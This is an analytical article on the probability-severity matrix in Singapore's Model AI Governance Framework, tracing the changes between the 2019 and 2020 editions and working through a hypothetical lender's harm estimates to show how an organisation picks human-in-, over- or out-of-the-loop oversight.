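# Singapore's probability-severity matrix for deciding how far humans should oversee an AI system

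## What the matrix is and how it changed between 2019 and 2020

An organisation that uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to decide how far people should oversee it. A person can approve every decision before it takes effect, supervise the system and step in when something goes wrong, or stay out of its decisions. Singapore's Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework (the Model Framework) helps organisations choose among these options with a two-by-two matrix that has the probability of harm on one axis and the severity of harm on the other.

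The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), Singapore's data protection regulator, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media, are both named on the documents. By statute, IMDA is also the PDPC. Singapore released the first edition of the framework for public consultation and pilot adoption on 23 January 2019, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos (IMDA, *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework*, 2019). The second edition, the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), followed in Davos on 21 January 2020. A self-assessment guide and a compendium of company cases accompanied it (IMDA, *Singapore and World Economic Forum driving AI Adoption and Innovation*).

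Adopting the Model Framework is voluntary and does not exempt an organisation from existing law or its sector's rules. The PDPC wrote it for organisations in any industry that deploy AI at scale, not for those that only update off-the-shelf software that now contains some AI. It covers four areas: choosing the level of human involvement, internal governance, operations management (mainly the handling of data and models) and communication with stakeholders. In *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, Tan (2026) reported the government's position that existing guidelines also apply to the risks of AI agents.

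### The three levels of involvement

In what the PDPC calls human-in-the-loop oversight, the AI only makes recommendations, and nothing happens until a person actively approves them. The official example is a doctor who uses AI to identify possible diagnoses and treatments for an unfamiliar condition, then makes the final decision on both. The PDPC says the system has to give the doctor enough information to decide, such as the factors behind a suggestion and how much weight each one carried.

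In the opposite case, human-out-of-the-loop, the AI decides and acts with no option of human override. One official example is a system that recommends products to shoppers based on their demographic and behavioural profiles, sometimes creating new profiles as it runs. In the other, an airline uses a machine learning model to forecast demand or likely disruptions, and a solver, a program that works out the best schedule, uses those forecasts without a human in the loop.

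Human-over-the-loop, also called human-on-the-loop, lies between these. The AI decides while a person supervises. The person can adjust the model's parameters while it runs, or take over when it fails or encounters something unexpected. The example is a GPS navigation system, which offers the driver several routes from one point to another. The driver picks one and can change the parameters during the trip, for instance because of congestion, without reprogramming the route.

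The GPS example is an odd fit because a driver who picks from a list of suggested routes looks more like the doctor with a list of suggested diagnoses than like a supervisor watching a machine decide. The mismatch arose because the example is older than the definition it now illustrates, as the 2018 discussion paper described below shows.

### The layout of the matrix

Severity runs up the side of the matrix and probability along the bottom. Each axis has two values, high and low, which gives four cells:

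| | Low probability of harm | High probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **High severity of harm** | High severity, low probability | High severity, high probability |
| **Low severity of harm** | Low severity, low probability | Low severity, high probability |

In both editions, the general figure does not assign a level of human involvement to any cell, and the PDPC does not set a line between high and low. It leaves each organisation to define harm and compute its probability and severity, because a hospital has different things to consider about a wrong diagnosis than a clothing shop does about a wrong recommendation.

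A second drawing of the matrix, which accompanies the only worked example, does show a level of oversight. In the example, an online shop wants to automate its recommendations of food products. The harm is a recommendation that doesn't match what the customer wants. Its severity may be low, since customers decide for themselves whether to buy, while its probability "may be high or low" depending on how well the system works. The PDPC concludes that the shop needs no human intervention and labels the drawing human-out-of-the-loop. The shop still reviews the arrangement regularly, so humans are out of the loop only for individual recommendations.

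The example gives some guidance for the bottom row of the matrix, where severity is low, but the PDPC warns that it is a simple case with clear-cut values. The top row has no worked example. The closest thing to a rule is a separate sentence on safety-critical systems, under which a person should be able to take control or, failing that, the system should allow a safe shutdown.

### What changed in the second edition

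The matrix dates from 2019, though some accounts mistakenly date it to 2020. The first edition of the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) includes the four cells, the axes and the food shop example. IMDA's *Annex C*, attached to the January 2019 press release, reproduced the matrix and the example. In the second edition, the PDPC changed the wording around the matrix, and the changes alter how much weight an organisation should put on it.

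In the 2019 edition, the PDPC said that an organisation should consider a decision's impact on the individual "using the probability-severity of harm matrix", and that "On that basis, the organisation identifies the required level of human involvement". The PDPC removed both sentences from the second edition, in 2020. It now calls the matrix a "design framework" to help organisations determine that level, and cautions that the matrix is not a complete list of what matters, since probability and severity are only "generally two of the more important factors".

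A new footnote in the 2020 text names three other factors: the nature of the harm (physical or intangible); its reversibility and the individual's ability to obtain recourse; and whether it is feasible or meaningful for a human to be involved at all. The PDPC gives high-speed financial trading and driverless vehicles as examples where human approval of each decision would not work. On a plain reading of the 2019 text, two systems in the same cell would call for the same level of human involvement. Under the 2020 text, the levels can differ, because one system's harm may be easy to undo and the other's permanent.

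The contrast between the 2019 and 2020 versions is easy to overstate. The matrix's cells were already blank in 2019, so an organisation could not read its level of oversight off the figure. The phrase "on that basis" meant that it should reason from probability and severity, but did not specify which level of oversight it should choose.

The PDPC also widened whose harm counts. The first edition covers harm to an individual that results from a decision about that individual. The second adds "(or organisation)" to both mentions of the individual. The new wording seems to cover a company that a decision is about, such as a small business applying for credit. It does not clearly cover the deploying company's own losses. The PDPC treats the deployer's commercial reputation elsewhere, as a separate type of risk that organisations may identify.

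Then there is the tone. In the same section of the Model Framework, the PDPC turned several instructions into suggestions:

| Subject | First edition (2019) | Second edition (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial objectives for using AI | Organisations "should decide" on them before deployment | Organisations "can start by deciding" on them |
| Differences in norms between countries | Organisations in several countries "should consider" them | Considering them is "desirable" |
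| Corporate values | They "should" guide the weighing of objectives against risks | They "should ideally" guide it |
| Continual review of risks | Organisations "should" carry it out | Carrying it out is "desirable" |
| Safety-critical systems | Organisations "should ensure" that a person can assume control | Ensuring this "would be prudent" |

The last row is the most striking because it covers the systems that can do the worst damage. The softening probably reflects a general redrafting more than second thoughts about the matrix, since the section on internal governance changed in the same way. Features that organisations "should include" in 2019 became features they "may wish to consider including" in 2020. The redrafting missed a highlighted box in the second edition, which still says that organisations "should decide" on their objectives before deploying AI. The PDPC did not mention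 the softer wording in its summary of changes and gave no reason for it.

The Model Framework is voluntary, so no "should" in it was ever binding. The wording matters most to an organisation that cites the framework as evidence of responsible practice, which is one of the uses the PDPC intended. Such an organisation has a lower standard to meet under the second edition.

Some smaller edits affect how to read the axes. In 2019 the PDPC showed that impact varies by contrasting autonomous medical diagnosis with the processing of a bank loan, the less serious case. In 2020 it replaced the loan with a product recommendation. It did not explain the change, but a refused loan is a poor example of a minor consequence. In the food shop example, the 2019 text has the shop review the severity of harm from time to time, and the 2020 text adds probability to that review. The PDPC also cut from this example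 its only illustration of the severity of a harm changing while the system stayed the same. In the 2019 version, the recommender might keep promoting sugary drinks to certain customers, and the shop should consider adjusting it as public concern about diabetes grew.

The section's title also changed, from "Determining AI Decision-Making Model" in 2019 to a longer one in 2020 about how far humans are involved in "AI-augmented decision-making". The PDPC explained that the new title reflects the content more accurately. During the consultation, the Non-Profit Working Group on AI, a group of Singapore data scientists, academics and volunteers, had asked for something similar. Its *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019) proposed "Assessing Risk and Calibrating Human Oversight", arguing that chatbots, search engines and image generators do not make decisions in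 any ordinary sense but still need human oversight. There is no evidence that this comment caused the change, and the PDPC adopted only half of the idea, adding human involvement to the title but keeping "decision-making", the term the group had objected to. The matrix therefore remains a tool for decisions about someone, and an organisation whose AI writes text or generates images has to adapt it.

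### The 2018 discussion paper and the origin of the "loop" terms

The matrix is older than the Model Framework. The PDPC adapted the framework's first edition from its *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data*, published on 5 June 2018. That paper already contains the three levels of human involvement and a "decision matrix" of the probability and severity of harm to consumers. They form the last of its four stages, after objectives, organisational governance and consumer relations.

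The 2018 paper is more definite than either later edition about what to do when probability and severity are both high. The PDPC suggested that an organisation that judges them so may decide that human-in-the-loop is the appropriate approach. A footnote adds that choosing human-in-the-loop does not amount to admitting that the system is dangerous. Given the risk of harm, the PDPC thought it would be appropriate to add processes for repeatability (the system behaves consistently in the same situation) and traceability (others can reconstruct how it reached a result). But since a human makes the final decision, the organisation might see no need to tell customers much about its internal processes.

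An earlier discussion paper tentatively paired the high-probability, high-severity cell with human-in-the-loop oversight as an example. The 2019 and 2020 discussions of the matrix do not repeat this pairing, so citing it as Singapore's rule overstates its status.

The GPS example also comes from the 2018 paper, where human-over-the-loop meant that a person "has made a choice" and relies on the system to suggest how to carry it out. A driver who enters a destination and receives suggested routes fits that definition. In the first edition, the PDPC redefined the level as one that lets humans adjust parameters while the algorithm runs. It kept the example, but the driver could now respond to congestion. In the second edition, it added the supervisory role and the power to take over, and kept the example again. The example fits this definition the least well of the three, so an organisation using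 the Model Framework today will find the 2020 definition a better guide.

In its 2018 paper, the PDPC credited the "loop" terms to a law review article on credit scoring, Citron and Pasquale's *The Scored Society* (2014). *The Scored Society* had borrowed them from the debate over autonomous weapons, specifically from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The report defines a human-in-the-loop weapon as one that can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon does so without any human input. The terms were already used in military circles by then, and the report quotes the US Air Force predicting that humans would increasingly be "on the loop" and no longer "in the loop".

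The second edition's account of human-over-the-loop, in which a supervisor can take control, is closer to the weapons literature than the PDPC's two earlier versions were. The PDPC cited no source for the probability-severity matrix, and its footnote crediting Citron and Pasquale covers only the three approaches to oversight.

Human Rights Watch used the terms to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Citron and Pasquale conceded that the stakes are far greater in war than in credit scoring, but argued by analogy that people should not be scored without expert oversight, and that a human reviewer should be able to respond to serious concerns about a score's fairness or accuracy. The PDPC instead presented the same categories as a set of options, in which leaving the human out is legitimate when little is at stake. It did not carry over Human Rights Watch's qualification to the middle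 category, which counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was nominally on the loop but supervision was very limited.

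## Estimating the severity and probability of harm

Before placing an AI system in one of the matrix's four cells, an organisation has to judge how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. In the Model Framework, the PDPC suggests starting from the commercial objective, weighing it against the risks, writing down the reasoning and reviewing it periodically. The PDPC provides no scale or formula, and leaves the calculation to each organisation and sector.

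The Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organizations (ISAGO), which accompanied the second edition, covers the same ground as a list of questions. IMDA and the PDPC developed it with the World Economic Forum, and it came out as the Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020). The AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up to promote AI testing, produced a primer four years later. *Where is your organisation on your responsible AI journey* (2024) still recommends ISAGO to organisations that want to validate their governance.

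Three of the questions in ISAGO relate directly to the matrix. The first is whether the organisation conducted "an impact assessment (e.g. probability and/or severity of harm)" on the people and organisations that the AI affects. The second is whether it implemented "the appropriate level of human involvement" based on that assessment. The third is whether it kept identifying, reviewing and mitigating risks after deployment. All three are yes-or-no questions. Because of the "and/or" in the first, an organisation that assessed only severity can truthfully answer yes to it.

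### The objective, the decision and the people affected

A hypothetical lender might use AI to handle 10,000 loan applications a month because it wants quicker answers and lower staff costs, the sort of objectives the PDPC has in mind. The PDPC advises organisations to consider a non-AI alternative if the costs of ethical AI use exceed the expected benefits, and ISAGO suggests a cost-benefit analysis. Neither the PDPC's advice nor ISAGO explains how to weigh a saving for the lender against a harm to an applicant. In its 2019 consultation response, the Non-Profit Working Group on AI asked the PDPC to recommend explicit measures of success, such as money saved, customer satisfaction and lack of discrimination. The 2020 section on human involvement does not include these measures.

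The lender then has to name the decision it is assessing. "Lending" is too broad, since an AI could refuse an application, approve it or set the interest rate, and each of these can go wrong differently. In some systems, staff make the final decision. The PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases* describes an AI scorecard at HSBC that sorts loan applicants into risk tiers, after which staff approve or decline them.

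The PDPC does not explain how finely to divide decisions, but an example in ISAGO shows why the division matters. A fraud system that blocks a shopper's card payment causes inconvenience, while one that blocks a company's payroll has more serious consequences. An organisation that assessed all "blocked transactions" together would miss this difference. For the lender, the decision is the refusal of a loan application.

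The next step is to list the people who could suffer harm. The PDPC's most useful prompts for this step are in its section on internal governance: who is most vulnerable, how the AI affects them, how to assess the scale of the impact and how to get feedback from them. ISAGO also suggests listing all internal and external stakeholders, and testing the system with customers or groups in society. The lender's list would include applicants it refuses who would have repaid, and applicants it approves for loans they can't afford.

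The working group called false positives and false negatives an important class of risks. It proposed comparing the AI's errors with those people make in the same job, and using the comparison to set the amount of human oversight. The PDPC did not add this to the section either. Without the comparison, an organisation can misjudge the AI's effect on harm. If the lender's staff wrongly refused 3% of applications and the AI wrongly refuses 2%, the AI has reduced the harm, but an assessment of the AI alone shows only the 2%.

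Some harms are missed when each decision is assessed on its own. The PDPC's example is an algorithm that recommends stocks. Each recommendation may suit the investor who receives it, but if enough investors make similar decisions at the same time, the herding can make the whole market more volatile. The people who lose money may never have used the algorithm. This harm is hard to place in the matrix because both axes cover only harm to whoever the decision is about, so an organisation would probably have to assess it separately.

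Lending has a milder version of the problem. The PDPC notes that a credit rating that leads one lender to refuse a person may lead similar lenders to refuse them too. If several lenders bought the same model, it could make the same mistake about an applicant at each one.

Harm can also fall unevenly within a group of customers. Suppose that the lender's AI wrongly refuses 200 of its 10,000 applicants, an overall error rate of 2%. If 2,000 of the applicants are self-employed and 120 of them are wrongly refused, their error rate is 6%, while everyone else's is 1%. ISAGO suggests testing error rates for different subgroups, but lists this among the fallbacks for models that an organisation can't explain, far from the questions on impact. An organisation that works only through the section on human involvement would miss it.

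### Rating severity

The PDPC illustrates severity with comparisons. For instance, it says that product recommendations or automatic approval of travel insurance may pose lower risks to individuals than algorithmic trading facilities for sophisticated investors. Such comparisons help an organisation rank its systems, but they don't set a threshold between low and high severity.

The PDPC does score risks numerically in its *Guide to Data Protection Impact Assessments* (2021), a later edition of guidance to which ISAGO refers organisations. In the guide's assessment of a fictional marathon's registration website, the lack of a process for people to withdraw their consent gets 5 for impact, 3 for likelihood and an overall rating of 15. The guide is about personal data, so it does not cover how a lender should score a wrongly refused loan. Its arithmetic is also inconsistent, with an impact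 of 4 and a likelihood of 3 producing a rating of 12 in one row and 15 in another.

The lender could put a money value on the harm instead. Say that a wrong refusal costs an applicant S$1,500 on average, through a dearer loan elsewhere, delay and time spent on an appeal. The AI wrongly refuses 2% of 10,000 applications, so the expected harm is:

10,000 × 0.02 × S$1,500 = S$300,000 a month

This figure leaves out the harm from wrong approvals. It also depends heavily on the assumed harm of S$1,500 per refusal. At S$500 per refusal the total would be S$100,000, and at S$5,000 it would be S$1 million. The Model Framework has no method for valuing harm in money, and some harms, such as the distress of a refusal, are hard to value this way. A single figure also doesn't show whether a harm is reversible, which is one of the factors the PDPC added in 2020. The PDPC treats a loan refusal as reversible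 if the customer can provide more evidence of creditworthiness.

An average can hide a few very bad outcomes. Of the 200 people, 190 might lose S$500 each, while the other 10 lose S$20,500 each because their home purchases fall through. The average is still S$1,500. A lender could reasonably rate the severity as low based on the average or high based on the worst case, and the PDPC does not say which to use.

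Whichever the lender chooses, it has to use the probability of that same harm. The chance of losing S$20,500 is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. If the lender combined this worst-case loss with the 2% chance of any wrong refusal, it would get an expected harm of S$4.1 million a month, nearly 14 times the correct figure. It is safer to enter the two outcomes in the matrix separately, as a fairly common small loss and a rare large one.

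### Putting a number on probability

The PDPC says less about probability. It settled the food shop example on severity alone. Its shorter guide, *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), omits probability and reduces the same example to two questions, "What is the harm?" and "Is it a serious problem?" The omission matters little when the worst outcome is an unwanted snack, but it leaves the lender without an example of how to assess probability.

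The lender's difficulty is that its figures support either label:

| Basis | Wrong refusals | Expected harm | Plausible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One application | 2% chance | S$30 | Low probability |
| One month | 200 people | S$300,000 | High probability |
| One year | 2,400 people | S$3.6 million | High probability |

A manager who wants to automate can point out that the AI avoids this error in 98 cases out of 100. Working from the same facts, a critic can reply that the lender is almost certain to harm someone this month, and that the best estimate is about 200 people.

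The PDPC defines the axes in terms of one decision about one individual, which supports using the rate per decision. This rate is also the natural figure for comparing the AI with a human loan officer, but it does not change with volume. A lender with 100 applications a month and the same error rate harms two people a month, yet it gets the same label as the lender that harms 200. The PDPC's prompt about the scale of the impact suggests that this difference should matter.

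One reasonable solution is to use the rate per decision for probability and report the number of people next to it. Using monthly totals on both axes would count volume twice. It is at least as important for the lender to set the basis, and the line between low and high, before seeing the results. Otherwise whoever fills in the matrix can pick the basis that gives the answer they prefer.

### Risk before and after human review

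The estimate also depends on whether it includes the effect of human checks. Suppose a member of staff reviews every refusal and catches half of the wrong ones. Wrong refusals fall from 200 to 100 a month, which is 1% of applications, and expected harm falls to S$150,000. If the lender treats anything under 1.5% as a low probability, a manager who sees the 1% would put the system in a low-probability cell and might conclude that it doesn't need a reviewer. But removing the reviewer would return the rate to 2%, which is above the lender's threshold.

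The manager's reasoning is circular. The rate is low because of the review, so it can't show that the review is unnecessary. The PDPC does not warn about this mistake, and its wording arguably makes it more likely. The matrix concerns harm from the organisation's decision, which in a human-in-the-loop system is the one a person has already approved. Read literally, the matrix therefore covers risk after review, which is the wrong figure for deciding whether to have a review.

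The marathon example in the PDPC's data protection guide counts existing checks in the same way. Inaccurate personal data gets 4 for impact but only 1 for likelihood, because the form already rejects phone numbers without eight digits and lets people review their details before submitting. This makes sense when the organiser is looking for gaps in existing safeguards, but it would be a mistake to use the score of 1 to argue for removing the checks.

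The solution is to estimate the risk twice. The risk without human review helps decide whether to have a reviewer, and the risk with review shows whether the remaining harm is acceptable. Mastercard seems to work in roughly this order. According to the PDPC, it first scores the risk of a proposed AI project, including the impact on individuals, and also looks for ways to reduce that risk. But the PDPC presents this as an example of internal governance and does not connect it to the matrix.

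In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, proposed guidelines under which financial institutions would assess an AI system's risk both before and after applying controls, according to *Singapore*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, a note by another firm, Rahmat Lim & Partners, lists the three headings of the proposed assessment as impact, complexity and reliance, so probability is not a separate heading.

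MAS issued the guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they take effect in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* also describes an industry handbook that covers how to assess the materiality of AI risks. A real lender in Singapore would therefore find more help in its sector's guidance than in the Model Framework, much as the PDPC intended when it left the calculation to each sector.

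The "before controls" estimate has to leave out only the control the lender is deciding on, which here is human review. If the lender will keep its automatic check for typing errors either way, it can count the effect of that check in both estimates.

If the lender stores only its final decisions, it can measure only the error rate after review. To estimate the AI's own error rate, it needs to log the AI's recommendation separately from the reviewer's decision. Even then, the number of times the reviewer overrules the AI is a poor measure of the AI's errors, because the reviewer will miss some of them and will sometimes overrule a correct recommendation.

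### Measuring error rates

So far the 2% has been an assumption. A real lender would have to measure it, and ISAGO's suggestions for doing so are spread across its section on operations. One is a pilot, in which the organisation tries a proof of concept with customers and reviews how the AI performs. A pilot can still expose people to errors, though fewer people than a full launch would, and its results are misleading if the pilot customers differ from later ones.

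An organisation can also do a parallel run, keeping the old system working while it compares the new one with it. The best-documented case is DBS Bank's, in the PDPC's compendium. The bank built a model to filter the alerts from its anti-money-laundering system, many of which are false alarms. After training the model and testing it on older alerts, the bank ran it in parallel for four months, on about 4,600 alerts from about 2,500 customers. The published case gives these sample sizes but not the error rates DBS found.

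ISAGO describes a related technique in which a newer "challenger" model shadows every decision of the main one. If the challenger consistently does better, the patterns in the data have probably changed. This is a good warning sign, but a disagreement between the two models doesn't show which is right.

Neither a parallel run nor a challenger can show the lender how often the AI wrongly refuses applicants, because the lender never finds out whether those applicants would have repaid. An audit gives a better estimate. The lender could give an experienced loan officer a random sample of applications, without the AI's answers, and count the refusals that the officer would have approved. The weakness of this method is that it treats the officer's judgement as correct. The lender could instead lend to a few randomly chosen refused applicants and see whether they repay, but this is slow and could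 leave some of them with debts they can't pay.

Small samples also give imprecise estimates. If the officer checks 500 applications and finds 10 wrong refusals, the estimate is 2%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%. At the lender's volume, that is 110 to 360 people a month. If the line between low and high probability is 1.5%, the officer can't be confident which side the lender is on.

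Rare harms are much harder to measure. When a test finds no cases of some harm, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate at three divided by the number of cases tested. If a parallel run the size of DBS's found no cases, that result would still be compatible with a rate of about 1 in 1,500. For the lender, that would mean six or seven people a month. The actual upper limit would probably be higher, since the rule assumes independent cases and some of DBS's alerts came from the same customers.

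To show that a harm occurs less than once in 100,000 applications, the lender would need about 300,000 applications without an instance, which would take it two and a half years. By then the model and the applicants would probably have changed. ISAGO recommends what-if scenarios and adversarial testing (deliberately feeding a model difficult or misleading inputs), which can reveal that a serious failure is possible but not how often it will happen. In such cases the lender should record the probability as unknown, because "low" would suggest that someone had measured it.

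### Recording the reasons and setting a review date

The PDPC recommends that organisations record their assessment of harm in a risk impact assessment and review it periodically. It expects this to help when individuals, other businesses or regulators challenge the organisation. If a company plans to use AI in a way that conflicts with its own values, it should do so deliberately and document why. ISAGO also suggests keeping an archive so that the reasons remain available after staff leave. The Model Framework does not include a template for the risk impact assessment. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations later supplied one in its ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, voluntary guidance issued in 2024.

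If the lender records only "low severity, low probability", a later reader cannot tell whether it used the average or the worst case, or whether it counted the reviewer's corrections. The lender should write down those choices and the sources of the 2% and the S$1,500, so that someone else could repeat the calculation and reach the same cell.

The PDPC says reviews should happen "periodically" but names no interval. The World Economic Forum's guide suggests reviewing and retraining a model more often when the patterns in its data change faster, so a model that recognises cats needs less frequent attention than one that detects phishing. The guide also suggests alerting staff when performance drops or when incoming data drifts too far from the training data. DBS tracks its model's metrics every month, and its machine learning team reviews the model every six months.

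The lender could copy that timetable, but it should reassess sooner after some changes. If applications doubled to 20,000 a month, the error rate could stay at 2% while the number of people wrongly refused rose to 400. The lender would miss that increase if it checked only the rate, so it should also set a number of wrong refusals that triggers a new assessment.

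## Choosing the level of human involvement

After placing an AI system in a cell, an organisation still has to work out which of the three levels of involvement that cell requires. The food shop example gives the level for the two low-severity cells, but not for the two high-severity ones.

### The food shop and the low-severity cells

The shop wants to run more efficiently by using AI to recommend food based on each customer's browsing and past purchases. The PDPC considers the severity of a poor recommendation low, and concludes on that basis alone that the shop can choose a human-out-of-the-loop approach.

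The drawing beside the example has only that label. The PDPC never decides whether the shop's probability of harm is high or low, so the label has to cover both low-severity cells. If it covered only one, the shop would need to know its error rate before it could use the answer. The example therefore sets a rule for the low-severity half of the matrix that a human can stay out of the decisions, however often the AI gets them wrong.

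That is sensible for one unwanted snack, but the rule works less well for a system that keeps promoting sugary drinks, an example noted in the first edition. IMDA's press annex makes clearer that concern about diabetes grows after the shop has deployed its models. The second edition has only a general reminder that norms and values evolve.

The PDPC presented the drinks as an example of changing public attitudes, but they also show how harm can build up over many small decisions. Suppose a customer sees ten recommendations for sugary drinks a week and accepts one in ten, which adds 52 drinks a year. No single recommendation does noticeable damage, so someone who scores each decision separately, as the definition of the axes suggests, would rate all 520 of the year's recommendations as low severity. For a customer at risk of diabetes, their combined effect might deserve a higher rating.

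Moving the shop to human-in-the-loop would not solve this. An employee asked to approve one soft drink recommendation would reasonably approve it, because the problem only shows up across hundreds of them. The 2019 remedy, in which somebody looks at what the system promotes to whom and changes the model, fits the harm better. The AI can handle individual recommendations as long as the shop also rates the severity of a year's worth of them.

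### The two high-severity cells

The PDPC suggests that organisations test the matrix on cases with harder ethical dilemmas than the food shop's, but doesn't work through one. *Singapore's AI Governance Framework* (2019), an outside set of notes on the first edition, points out that the framework doesn't explicitly map the matrix to the three levels, although its text implies that human control should increase with severity and probability.

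When the probability and severity of harm are both high, what the matrix implies is probably enough to choose the level of oversight. Human-in-the-loop is the obvious candidate, and the PDPC suggested it in 2018. An organisation in this position should also ask whether to deploy the system at all. The choice is difficult when severity is high but probability is low.

*Responsible AI Made Easy*, a short primer the PDPC published in April 2020, seems to settle the matter. It replaces the matrix's two axes with a single scale of "severity and probability of harm", from low to high. Human-out-of-the-loop is at the low end, human-over-the-loop in the middle and human-in-the-loop at the high end.

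The three levels of human involvement are easy to put in order, but ordering the matrix's four cells takes a rule for trading severity against probability, which the primer doesn't provide. Systems that score low on both go at one end and systems that score high on both go at the other, but the order of the mixed cells depends on the rule. For example, a 0.1% chance of losing S$20,500 and a 4.1% chance of losing S$500 both have an expected harm of S$20.50, so they rank equally by expected harm. The first ranks much higher by severity, and the second ranks higher by probability. An organisation that can't decide may put both mixed cells in the middle and end up with human-over-the-loop for a rare, grave harm, without any reason to think that a supervisor would prevent it.

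The Model Framework does not settle which level of human involvement suits a rare but grave harm, and there is a case for each level. The ASEAN Guide later assigned levels to the matrix's cells. There are also hints that severity should count for more than probability. The primer uses severity alone to settle the food shop example, and IMDA's later framework for AI agents says a human should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, without requiring that the harm also be likely.

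**Human-in-the-loop** is the only level at which a person reviews every case before anything happens, which matters most when the harm is permanent. It also protects against harm when the probability was rated "low" on the basis of few or no cases. Its weakness is that people tend to stop checking when the AI is almost always right. If one decision in 1,000 is dangerous and a reviewer handles 50 a day, the reviewer will see a dangerous one about every 20 working days, and the AI will be right every time in between.

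In human-over-the-loop oversight, a supervisor watches for warning signs, such as unusual inputs or a sudden jump in refusals, instead of reviewing every decision. This works for harms that develop slowly or come in clusters, such as when a model starts to fail because its data has changed. It does little to prevent harm from a single bad decision that looks like all the others and takes effect immediately.

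A **human-out-of-the-loop** approach can be the safest choice, even when the possible harm is grave, if a person would be slower or less accurate than the machine. A driverless car that has to brake for a child can't wait for approval. Its safety has to come from testing, hard limits on what the system may do, and automatic fallbacks. The case for removing human review is much weaker when the only objection to it is the expense.

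Two systems in this cell can therefore end up at opposite levels of human involvement for good reasons. A bank can usually wait a day for someone to read the file before it refuses a mortgage, but the car has less than a second. The matrix doesn't include the time available for review, so the organisation has to consider it separately.

### Considerations that can override the cell

Since 2020, the PDPC's footnote to the matrix has listed some considerations of this kind, starting with whether the harm is physical or intangible. The PDPC doesn't say which type of harm should weigh more. Most organisations would presumably want a person more involved in decisions that could injure someone. But intangible harm can also be serious, and in 2018 the PDPC counted psychological, emotional and economic harm alongside physical harm.

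The type of harm can also affect what kind of oversight would help. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI gave the example of an AI trained to understand and speak only in American or British accents. Someone has to identify the people it can't understand and retrain the system, because approving its outputs one by one would not help them.

In its advice on communicating with consumers, the PDPC considers it reasonable to let a person ask for human review when a fully autonomous decision may have a material effect on them. It also suggests that organisations offer a review channel if they don't let people opt out of the AI. These systems are still human-out-of-the-loop, because a human gets involved only on request and after the decision has taken effect, but review gives the person affected a chance to have it reversed.

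How much an appeal process helps depends on who uses it. Suppose that half of the 200 people whom the lender's AI wrongly refuses each month appeal, and that a loan officer reverses 80% of those refusals. Then 80 people get their loans late and 120 don't get them at all. The 100 who never appealed may well include the people least able to argue with a bank. Nobody is likely to appeal against a wrong approval. Reversing a refusal also doesn't always undo its consequences, since an applicant who wins an appeal a month later may already have lost the home they wanted to buy.

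The footnote's last consideration is whether a human can feasibly or meaningfully take part. The PDPC's examples are high-speed trading and driverless vehicles. In ISAGO, the World Economic Forum adds systems that make thousands or millions of tiny decisions, such as forecasting an airline's need for spare parts or restocking shops each day. It says that simple explanations for the people affected become important when no human is involved.

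Many cases are less clear than these, and a simple calculation helps. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where losses are high, compares the reviewer time available with the time needed to review every output properly. If the lender's reviewers need ten minutes per application, 10,000 applications a month take about 1,670 hours. Ten reviewers working 140 hours each provide 1,400 hours, or 84% of the time needed. Either about 1,600 applications go unreviewed or each gets a little over eight minutes. The paper cites evidence from patent offices that examiners who had less time per application after a promotion searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average.

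If a person is too slow to approve each decision, that rules out one level of involvement but doesn't reduce the harm. Nobody can approve each trade in a high-speed trading system, for example, but someone can limit its positions in advance and halt it when losses mount, which is human-over-the-loop. If no workable level of involvement reduces the risk enough, the organisation should restrict what the AI may do or not deploy it. The footnote leaves this out, and a busy reader could take "operationally unfeasible" as permission to automate.

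ISAGO also lists the organisation's appetite for risk, its operating costs and its customers' experience as factors. The World Economic Forum notes, for example, that an organisation might reduce human intervention to give customers a better experience. These are legitimate interests, but they belong with the commercial objective. An organisation that reduces human involvement because of them should record them as the reason, rather than present the decision as a finding about harm.

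#### Safety-critical systems

The rule for safety-critical systems is human control or else a safe shutdown. The PDPC also advises that the AI should give the person in control enough information to make meaningful decisions. The World Economic Forum adds that a system can return to a safe state after a failure, and that a model can flag cases for human review when its output is significantly uncertain, for instance because the input lies outside the range of its training data.

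This rule is a minimum for every cell of the matrix. A safety-critical system with neither an override nor a safe shutdown doesn't meet it, even if harm is very unlikely. The rule doesn't require a human to approve each decision, so human-over-the-loop is enough. The PDPC doesn't define "safety-critical", but including lending would be hard to justify.

Both options need testing in practice. A warehouse robot is usually safe once it stops, but a car has to get off the road first because stopping in the fast lane is dangerous. Taking control requires time. A driver who has been reading for half an hour can't make a meaningful decision in one second, so the developer should compare how long a handover takes with how quickly the harm develops.

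### Where one level ends and the next begins

In practice, it is often hard to tell which of the three levels an organisation is using. A good test is what happens if the person does nothing. If the AI's decision does not take effect, the human is in the loop. If it goes ahead but the person could have stopped it, the human is over the loop. If it goes ahead and nobody could have stopped it, the human is out of the loop. The test follows from the PDPC's definitions, since human-in-the-loop decisions need an "affirmative" human action.

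The GPS example doesn't clearly pass this test. In the first edition, the PDPC used GPS navigation to illustrate human-over-the-loop, but in its advice on disclosure it wrote that the user "makes the decision on which route to take", which describes human-in-the-loop. The second edition drops that sentence and keeps the illustration.

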